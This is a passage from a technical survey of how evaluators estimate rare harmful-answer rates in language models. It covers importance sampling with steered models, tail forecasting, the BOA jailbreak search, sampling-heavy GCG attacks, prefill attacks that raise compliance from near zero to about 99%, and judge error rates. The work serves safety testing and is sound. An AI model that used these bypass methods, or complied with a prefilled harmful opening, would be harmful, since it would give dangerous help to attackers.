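The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. The unsafe model produces answer $y$ with probability $q(y \mid x)$, so the average value of one term is

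$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\, h(y)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, h(y) = r$$

The $q$ cancels only if it is positive for every harmful answer the original model can give. If the unsafe model could never give some of those answers, the sum would leave them out and the estimate would be too low on average.

Suppose a tester draws 500 answers from the unsafe model, 250 are harmful, and each harmful one has a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives a risk of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of that estimate. Direct sampling would need five million answers to match that precision, 10,000 times as many. In practice, the reduction is far smaller because the weights are unequal.

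### When the unsafe model fails differently

Suppose the original model still has a 1 in 10,000 risk, but a fifth of its harmful answers are plain instructions and the rest put the same content inside a story. The unsafe model writes the plain form in half of its answers and the story form in 1 in 100,000.

| Form | Probability, original model | Probability, unsafe model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
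| Plain instructions | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Story | 0.00008 | 0.00001 | 8 |

In 99.5% of 500-answer samples, no story appears and the estimate is about 0.00002, five times too low. In the other 0.5%, a single story raises the estimate above 0.016, at least 160 times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but any single run is off by a factor of about five or more. A sample without a story also looks reliable, because it contains about 250 harmful answers of equal weight.

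Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the variance in a form that separates the two things a tester has to get right:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{r^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-s}{s} + \frac{\chi^2}{s}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the share of the unsafe model's answers that are harmful, and the chi-square divergence $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the unsafe model amplifies different harmful answers. The divergence is zero when every harmful answer becomes more likely by the same factor. In the two-form example it is about 32,000, which makes the variance more than six times that of direct sampling, so a more unsafe model can give a worse estimate.

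Long answers make this harder, since the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the unsafe model makes each of 200 tokens 5% less likely than the original does, the answer's weight is about 28,500.

The ideal unsafe model would be the original restricted to its harmful answers. Every weight would then equal $r$, so one sample would be enough. Building this model would require knowing $r$, so testers look for an approximation.

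### A steered model as the unsafe version

Angell and colleagues make their unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes and needs no further training. They find the direction in that activity that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then partly suppress it so that the model refuses less often.

Two adjustments keep the steered model close to the original. Researchers can blend the two models' probabilities at each token, so the steered model can produce anything the original can. With an equal blend, no single token can raise the weight by more than a factor of two. Researchers can also let the steered model write only the opening and have the original write the rest. The tokens after the switch have a ratio of exactly 1, so only the opening affects the weight. This second adjustment fits the finding by Qi and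 colleagues that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens.

The cross-entropy method chooses the strength of steering, the blend and the switching point, using a tenth of the requests. It draws trial answers under random settings, weights the harmful ones to correct for the difference between those settings and the original model, and keeps the setting that makes the weighted answers most probable. That setting is then used for every request.

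On benchmark requests, the resulting estimates mostly agreed with those from direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report estimating risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But they checked these estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, which at that risk contain one harmful answer on average. A single harmful answer is compatible with any risk from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. They also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answers, so the comparison does not test the estimates for the rarest failures.

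The method also works on failures unrelated to refusal. Angell and colleagues tested it on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. One was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards each fault, and a larger model judged whether the answers showed the fault and still made sense. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

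### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

A tester with a safe and an unsafe version can also use the models in between. Logit path extrapolation, introduced in 2026, mixes the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities. With a share $\lambda$ of the original model, the mixed model gives token $u$ the probability

$$p_\lambda(u) \propto p(u)^{\lambda}\, q(u)^{1-\lambda}$$

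The tester measures the failure rate at several values of $\lambda$ where failures are common, plots the logarithm of the rate against $\lambda$, and extends a straight line to $\lambda = 1$, the original model. If the rates at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the line reaches 1 in 10 million at $\lambda = 1$. Small errors in the slope compound over that distance. If the rate fell by a factor of 8 instead of 10 with each 0.1 increase in $\lambda$ after 0.6, the rate at $\lambda = 1$ would be about 1 in 4 million.

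The paper that introduced the method reports that it matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and beat importance sampling. The score measured how well the method distinguished requests that the model sometimes complied with from requests that it never complied with in 100,000 tries, so a method could score well and still get the probabilities wrong.

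*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures. Its method takes a model before and after safety fine-tuning, reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities, and continues past the starting model until failures are common. The main example is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples from each version usually contained no failures, so they could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped, and direct sampling took a few hundred thousand samples to settle the question.

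ALE needs only one batch of about 1,000 judged answers, because each failure carries information about the slope as well as the rate. If $P(\alpha)$ is the failure rate at amplification $\alpha$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y \mid x)\;\middle|\; y \text{ is a failure}\right]$$

The tester uses the token probabilities to compute how quickly each sampled failure would become more likely with more amplification. The average of these values estimates the slope of a straight line, which the tester extends back to the original model to estimate its failure rate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates counted directly in large samples, at rates down to a few in 100,000.

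The same experiments include real cases of the two-form problem. On one coding task, the amplified model's failures included none of the programs found among the fine-tuned model's failures. Reweighting the amplified failures gave an estimate about 75 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. On tasks where the amplified model reproduced nearly all the fine-tuned model's failures, reweighting was usually better, and one extrapolation was five times too high. A tester cannot know in advance which situation applies, because measuring the overlap requires the large direct sample that both methods are meant to avoid. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore report both estimates from the same batch. A large gap between them is a warning, but agreement does not prove that either is right, since both depend on the failures that the amplified model happened to write.

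### Other ways to reach rare answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use an unsafe model. It starts many answers from the original model and pauses them at checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, then copies some from groups with few answers and drops some from groups with many. Each partial answer carries a share of the total probability, and the method preserves each group's total, so the final estimate is unbiased.

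The new method has an advantage when the definition of harm widens after the test. On a small story-writing model, lowering the toxicity score that counted as a failure and reusing the old samples left the importance sampling estimate 58% below the reference, because its unsafe model had been aimed at the narrower definition. Most versions of the new method stayed within about 2% of the reference.

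Liu and colleagues also report smaller errors than Angell and colleagues' method gives on Llama-3.1-8B, but that comparison is weak. For the disinformation request, the direct risk was 2.6%, which 1,024 direct samples can estimate with a standard error of about 19% of its value. Their version of the unsafe model was also hardly unsafe, since it gave harmful answers in only 2.3% of draws, no more often than the original.

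For much rarer events, Yang and colleagues train the unsafe version instead of steering it. Training makes the event more likely, and it penalises drift from the original model more heavily when the importance weights become unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion, could be established independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. Errors were still large. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The events were also much simpler than a harmful answer, and the largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters.

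### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues used these estimates, which take less computation, to compare the original requests with harmless rewordings by Grok-3. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

| Model | Risk, original wording | Risk, worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
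| Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |

A few direct samples are enough to check the figures in the last column, and when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the riskiest rewordings, harmful answers did appear sooner. The tiny risks for the original wording are less certain. The estimate will be too low if the unsafe model misses the usual form of the original model's failures, and 10,000 samples are too few to check a risk of 1 in 10 million. The differences would be large even if these estimates were too low. If Llama's true risk with the original wording were 3 in 10,000, for example, the worst rewording would still have raised it about 900-fold.

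A precise estimate for one wording is of little use for estimating the risk when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words. To estimate that risk, a tester needs to know how it varies across prompts, and especially how high it goes.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the risks of a few hundred prompts to predict the highest risk among tens of thousands. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. According to this theory, the far tail of many distributions has one of a few simple shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

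They convert each prompt's risk $r$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log r)$, which rises with the risk. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. If the tail has the shape known as Gumbel, then for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds has $S = 1/n$, so

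$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

(The paper prints this last step with the sign of $b$ reversed.) When the formula is converted back to risks, $-\log r$ for the worst of $n$ prompts shrinks as a power of $n$. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 1 in a million and one in 1,000 has a risk above 1 in 100,000. As the number of prompts rises from 100 to 1,000, $-\log r$ is multiplied by 0.83, falling from 13.8 to 11.5. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 8.0, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is a risk of about 1 in 3,000.

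Most of Jones and colleagues' tests concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Sampling answers to all of them would have taken too much compute, so they usually computed the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which takes a single pass through the model. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions.

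Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

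In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment is harmful, and found that it can be high even when no single prompt is especially risky.

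Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with importance sampling estimates of the full risk, which count every harmful answer and not just one wording of it. They estimated the risks of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, used 30% to fit the forecast, and predicted the chance that the worst of $n$ new prompts would exceed a threshold $\tau$:

$$1 - \Pr(r \le \tau)^n$$

The predictions were close, but the test was easy. The rewordings were split at random into a larger and a smaller part, so almost every request in the larger part also had a rewording in the smaller one. The larger part was also little more than twice the size of the smaller one, while Jones and colleagues extrapolated a hundredfold or more.

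Neither group tested what happens when users start asking different things. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Their fit also depends on just ten prompts, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

Tail-shape estimates can mislead even without such a change. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) compared four models on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. With proper checks, the shape of the tail distinguished the models no better than their average score and the average of their worst tenth did. Small samples, scores with a fixed upper limit and a convenient choice of where the tail begins could each have produced a spurious but publishable difference. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if safety training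 lowers every score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape, and a forecast that was too low before training may still be too low afterwards. It proposes training agents so that forecasts from a small set of tasks hold on a larger one.

### Rare inputs to a model that does not vary

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token under greedy decoding, where the only randomness is in the input. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and eight artificial kinds of input, such as strings of random English words. They found the true probabilities by taking about four billion samples for each combination of model and input type. They then tested how well methods limited to 65,536 model runs could estimate probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

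One approach, importance sampling over inputs, searches for inputs that produce the target token and reweights them to match the original distribution. The other, activation extrapolation, does not require finding such an input. Its best version splits the model's final internal state on each input into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real states into over four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of those that would produce the token.

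Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, but Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation because some inputs are practically impossible to find. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, researchers could estimate how often a chosen output occurs by treating the hash as random, even though they couldn't find an input that produces it. A hidden trigger for harmful behaviour could be similarly hard to find.

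In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) address cases where a search finds nothing and the estimate collapses to zero. They adapt multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps that each succeed one time in ten. Applied to the models' internal states, this method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's main measure penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as much as one ten times too high.

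### Who can use these methods

Most of these methods need more access than an ordinary user has.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Direct sampling | The ability to send requests |
| Forecasting by Jones and colleagues | Probabilities of a supplied answer, or many sampled answers per prompt |
| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | The weights, to steer the model |
| Logit path extrapolation and ALE | All next-token probabilities from the model and a less safe version |
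| Weighted ensembles by Liu and colleagues | The ability to continue partial answers, and internal activity for the more accurate versions |
| Trained unsafe versions by Yang and colleagues | Weights that the tester can train |
| Methods of Wu and Hilton | Internal activity or gradients |

A developer has all of this for its own models, usually including earlier versions with less safety training. Anyone can get most of it for an open-weight model. Outside testers of a hosted model normally cannot, and the substitutes are poor. On the story-writing model, the weighted-ensemble version that used only the judge's scores was less efficient than direct sampling. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only prefilling and token probabilities, but the hosting service would have to offer both.

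Besides access, there is another obstacle when the model is an agent that can act on real systems. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting work by causing many failures, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that this may be dangerous when the failures are severe. An agent can delete a database before the judge marks the action as a failure, whereas a harmful text answer does nothing until someone uses it.

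## Searching for harmful answers that ordinary sampling seldom reaches

A model's risk of giving a harmful answer depends partly on the decoding settings, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can change. As Lin and colleagues recount, Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing these settings alone could shift the success rate of harmful requests to open models. Huang's group suggested that safety training had overfitted to the default settings, so a model that looked safe under them could fail under others.

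One response is to re-estimate the per-query risk for each combination of settings. Another is to check whether any harmful answer has a probability above a chosen threshold. The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same model. A million differently worded harmful answers, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million, add up to a per-query risk of 1%, but a search limited to answers more likely than 1 in 10 million would find none of them. A single harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 5 million would pass that threshold but add almost nothing to the risk.

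### The jailbreak oracle problem

Lin and colleagues made the question of existence precise. Their problem takes a model, a prompt $x$, a decoding strategy, a judge and a threshold $\tau$, and asks whether there is an answer $y$ that the judge counts as harmful and that satisfies

$$p(y \mid x) \ge \tau(|y|)$$

Here $p$ is the probability under the chosen decoding strategy and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. A jailbreak oracle is a procedure that can answer this question. Greedy decoding makes the problem trivial because it produces only one answer to check.

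The threshold has to depend on length because every further token lowers an answer's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 12%, and one of 200 tokens has a probability of 7 in 10 billion. A fixed threshold would exclude nearly all long answers or admit nearly any short one. Lin and colleagues therefore compare an answer with what is typical for its length:

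$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon\, L_n, \qquad L_n = \mathbb{E}\left[p(y_{1:n} \mid x)\right]$$

$L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a sampled answer. They estimated it from answers to harmless prompts. They mostly set $\varepsilon$ to 1 in 10,000, so a harmful answer counts if it is at least a ten-thousandth as probable as an average answer of the same length.

They describe this setting as covering harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but $\varepsilon$ does not determine how often harmful answers appear. $L_n$ equals the chance that two independently sampled answers share their first $n$ tokens, which is tiny for long answers, and the threshold is 10,000 times smaller. The frequency also depends on how many different harmful answers there are, which the definition does not specify.

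### Guided search

There are far too many possible answers to check them all. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find the harmful ones, because it keeps drawing the most probable answers, which for a safety-trained model are mostly refusals.

Lin and colleagues' program, BOA, starts with a few ordinary samples, since some prompts produce a harmful answer quickly. If none of these is harmful, the program searches the tree of partial answers. It completes each partial answer in several ways, has the judge score the results, and extends the most promising partial answer first. Near the beginning of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect, it gives unlikely tokens the same chance as likely ones. Later in the answer, it follows the model's own probabilities, which keeps the text coherent. Refusals get a low priority but stay in the queue, because models sometimes refuse and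 then comply. In one case, a model declined to write a series of posts calling global warming a hoax, then offered a "sample" of what the posts might look like.

The test used 128 harmful prompts and allowed ten minutes of search for each. For comparison, Lin and colleagues ran plain sampling until it had processed as many tokens as BOA.

| Model | Prompts broken by plain sampling | Prompts broken by BOA |
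|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 117 | 122 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 9 |

BOA did better on every model, but the difference was large only on Llama 3.1 8B. On the others it was between three and nine prompts, and the 80% improvement that Lin and colleagues report for Llama 2 is a difference of four prompts. The absolute figures should also be read with caution, because in development tests on Llama 2, BOA found harmful answers to between 53% and 70% of prompts, depending on which model scored them, compared with 7% in the main results.

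The number of broken prompts also depends on the threshold $\varepsilon$. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 16 at $\varepsilon = 1$ to 31 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 40 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$.

### What a failed search is worth

A harmful answer found by search proves that the model can produce one, and anyone who accepts the judge's verdict can check it. Finding nothing proves much less, partly because many searches run out of time. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a harmful answer for 31 prompts, ran out of time on 89 and completed the search without finding one on only 8. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the corresponding counts were 17, 53 and 58.

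The smaller model was harder to search because it had more candidate tokens per step (about 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the larger model) and longer refusals (23 tokens on average, compared with 12). At those rates, very roughly 280 million paths lead to the end of a typical refusal from the smaller model, and about 950 from the larger one. A search may therefore time out because the model's refusals are long, whether or not the model is safe.

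Lin and colleagues treat a completed search as a guarantee within the chosen threshold, but the search can miss answers that meet their definition. BOA drops a partial answer as soon as its probability falls below the threshold for its current length. That threshold falls as answers grow, so BOA could drop an answer with a very unlikely opening and a very predictable continuation, even though the complete answer would qualify. Qi and colleagues found something close to this pattern in safety-trained models. Lin and colleagues do describe BOA as a tool for falsification and its results as lower bounds on vulnerability.

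A failed search is also weak evidence that attackers using other methods would fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and defeated most of them.

A failure to find harmful answers is more informative when testers report how much effort they put into the search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across requests, below an estimated $14,000. The costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of 100. Readers can compare these estimates with what a particular kind of attacker could afford, which they couldn't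 do if testers reported only that they found nothing.

### Settings that let unlikely tokens in

Lin and colleagues also used BOA to test whether safety training overfits to default settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, they broke 24% of prompts with the default nucleus sampling and more than 90% with top-k sampling, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20.

The two rules have different effects when the model is confident in refusing. In the earlier example, where an answer opens with "I" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, nucleus sampling removes "Sure", but top-k sampling with $k$ set to 5 keeps it. Ordinary sampling with top-k will still draw "Sure" only about once in 100 tries, but a search for unlikely tokens can select it.

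For 30 of the 128 prompts, the search found no harmful answer under default settings but found one under every alternative that Lin and colleagues tried. This supports Huang's suggestion, though the result concerns one model and counts answers that a guided search can reach, whether or not users would often see them. A model that had undergone latent adversarial training largely avoided this weakness. That training teaches a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its internal activity, and the search found harmful answers to none of the prompts under default settings and to three under top-k sampling.

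Raising the sampling temperature makes harmful answers more likely only up to a point. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sampled Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 times per request without any attack and got at least one harmful answer to 65% of requests. The success rate was highest near temperature 1 and dropped sharply above that because the answers stopped making sense.

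### Better prompts or more samples

Evaluators often judge an attack prompt by the single answer it produces under greedy decoding, which can badly understate the prompt's ability to elicit harmful answers. In one set of attack prompts against Qwen3 8B, 13% succeeded under greedy decoding, but Lin and colleagues found harmful answers to 47% by searching with BOA. For a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 25% and 39%.

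Beyer and colleagues ask how an attacker, or a tester playing one, should divide a fixed amount of computing between improving the prompt and sampling answers to it. With $T$ rounds of improvement and $n_t$ answers sampled in round $t$, the total cost has to stay within a budget $B$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_{\text{improve}} + n_t\, C_{\text{sample}}\right) \le B$$

Many existing attacks use almost all their compute to improve the prompt, then sample a single answer at the end. This is inefficient because one round of improvement takes 35 to 392 times as much compute as sampling one 256-token answer. For GCG, a well-known attack that searches step by step for text to append to a request, the ratio is 92. At that ratio, 250 rounds take as much compute as sampling 23,000 answers, so sampling 200 answers at the end instead of one would add less than 1% to the total.

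Researchers tested five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. Matching the harm achieved by the standard version of an attack took the least compute when they stopped improving the prompt much earlier and sampled 100 to 200 responses. This reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 100. With equal compute, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points. When they aimed for more harm than the standard attacks achieved, the best number of samples was at or near 500, the most they tried, so the optimum could be higher.

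The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. After 250 rounds of GCG, with one sample per request, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful answer to 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 37%. With 50 samples per request, Gemma gave at least one harmful answer to 87% and Llama to 79%. A tester who drew one answer per request would have recommended the wrong model for settings where people can try repeatedly. All four models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often such reversals happen among larger models.

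Beyer and colleagues found that improving a prompt mostly reduces refusals and hardly affects how harmful the remaining answers are. This explains why more samples help so much. Once a prompt gets past refusal some of the time, sampling more answers takes little compute and can find the most harmful ones. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, one other attack consistently improved on their starting prompts. Some of the success that researchers credit to better prompts may therefore come from the extra answers an attack collects along the way.

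One of the four models was a version of Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues had trained to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. Under GCG, it gave harmful answers to 4% of requests when sampled once and 52% when sampled 50 times. Beyer and colleagues obtained about the same result with a version of the attack designed only to make the first token less predictable. They suspect that the training covered too narrow a range of harmful openings.

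### Supplying the opening

Prefilling removes the need to search for an unlikely opening, because the tester writes it. To see what this measures, take all the possible openings $o$ of some fixed length. The per-query risk is

$$r(x) = \sum_o p(o \mid x)\; P(\text{harmful} \mid x, o)$$

Prefilling measures how often a model continues harmfully after one chosen opening. If a model would start with that opening once in a billion answers and then continue harmfully 99% of the time, the prefilling test gives a rate of 99%, but the opening adds about one in a billion to the probability of a harmful answer in ordinary sampling.

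Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, ran the largest such test so far, on 50 models from six providers. They used 179 requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried 115 openings for each. As a baseline, they also sent each plain request 115 times, so the number of attempts could not explain a difference between the two. They counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed, and neither judge saw the opening.

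Even without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Other models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking, gave no harmful answers to most of them. With prefilling, the rate approached 100% for nearly all of the large recent models and reached 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

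Success is less clear-cut for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Several of these models put detailed harmful content in the reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as harmful. That makes sense for someone running the weights, who can read everything the model writes, but it would overstate the risk from a service that hides the reasoning.

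Forcing a model to answer can also make its answers worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to 25% of requests when testers put the opening in its reasoning, and to at least 99% when they left the reasoning empty and put the opening in the final answer. But without its reasoning, the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 96% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the type of opening. An opening tailored to the model produced harmful answers to 92% of requests and lowered the score by only about 5 points. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct, but they expect that most were, because the models are generally accurate on harmless questions.

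The contrast between direct requests and prefilled ones is especially large for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. When they began its answer with a short, fixed piece of text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. An attacker who has that text needs no skill to adapt it to a new request.

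Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers. Some hosted models also allow prefilling, but normally only through an API (a programming interface), not in a chat window. DeepSeek's official API allowed it in May 2026, when Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine used it to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model blocked all direct harmful requests but complied with 99.6% of prefilled ones. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to promote prefilling as a way to control the format of answers. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept it, according to release notes from the software maker Agno (*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026).

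### Forced answers and normal use

A developer could object that a forced or extremely improbable answer is irrelevant to normal use, and would be right about how often harmful answers occur. The 99.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not predict how often its users will receive harmful help. The 0.3% is a better guide, at least for people who ask in a similar way.

Someone who wants a harmful answer doesn't have to use the model normally, though. If they can prefill the answer, they choose its opening, so it doesn't matter how rarely the model would have produced that opening. For an open-weight model, the high figure is close to what a determined attacker would experience. Some of the harmful answers found by searching are also not improbable. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, which requires a harmful answer to be at least as probable as an average answer of its length, Lin and colleagues still found such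 answers to 16 of 128 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B.

A better objection is that the tester may be supplying the harmful content. Someone free to pick every token could make any model spell out a recipe it does not know, and a long enough opening could contain the recipe itself. The threshold in the oracle problem limits this. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 10,000, a search can make a few unlikely choices but cannot dictate a whole procedure. Prefilling tests guard against this problem by using a short opening without harmful content. The Kimi result is strong in this respect because it used one fixed piece of text, which cannot contain the answers to many different requests.

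The objection is strongest for a hosted model whose developer fixes the decoding settings and does not allow prefilling. A high prefilling rate then shows that the model can still produce the content and that little besides the opening of its response prevents it, but not how hard it would be for a user to get past that opening with a prompt alone. This was easy for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, which required only an ordinary prompt and about 15 minutes of effort and worked every time. Their prefilled opening took about 150 minutes to develop.

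## Deciding what counts as harmful when only the worst answer is kept

Every success rate so far depends on a judge, whether testers sampled the answers, searched for them or supplied their openings. Judges make mistakes, and one mistake is enough to spoil a result if a single flagged answer counts as a failure. Suppose all of a model's answers to a request are harmless, but the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the request counts as broken after $N$ answers is

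$$1-(1-f)^N$$

This is the formula for accumulating risk, with the judge's error rate in place of the model's per-query risk.

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | N = 50 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |

The first row of the table is realistic for difficult answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges on the same human-labelled answers to attack prompts. The lowest false-positive rates were 5.8% on a set of 400 answers and 3.9% on a set of 330 that left out refusals. Ordinary sampling produces mostly plain refusals, which should cause fewer mistakes. Mistakes also tend to cluster on certain requests, so inflation across a whole test set grows more slowly than the table suggests.

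Showing that a judge is accurate enough is even harder. With 10,000 answers per request, $f$ has to be about 1 in 200,000 to keep false alarms below 5% of requests. By the rule of three, establishing that would require the judge to make no mistakes on nearly 600,000 harmless answers checked by people, while Mu's second set has 257 harmless answers.

### Four success rates from one experiment

In the October 2026 study *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, researchers drew 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests from Llama 2-7B-Chat. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Three automatic procedures gave success rates of 100%, 80% and 50%, whereas all three had given 0% with one answer per request.

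Keyword matching gave the 100%. It counts a request as broken if any answer contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, so it also counts incoherent text and refusals worded differently. The 80% came from a classifier trained on pairs of answers in which people had preferred one for its helpfulness and harmlessness. The classifier gives each answer a risk score, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as harmful. A separate model chose which answer the classifier scored, so the result also depended on that choice. The 50% came from the model Qwen3-30B, which used StrongREJECT's written instructions to judge whether an answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

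The informal manual check gave about 42%. It relied on one author's own criteria, but it largely agreed with Qwen3-30B on the requests that model had counted as broken. That agreement matters because a small error rate could produce the same headline figure. A judge that scored all 100 answers to each request and wrongly flagged seven in 1,000 would produce a 50% success rate against a perfectly safe model.

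None of the three procedures was always the strictest. An attack that translates requests into less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. It ranked first among eight attacks by the first two measures and last by the third. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For an attack that wraps the request in fiction, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to Qwen3-30B.

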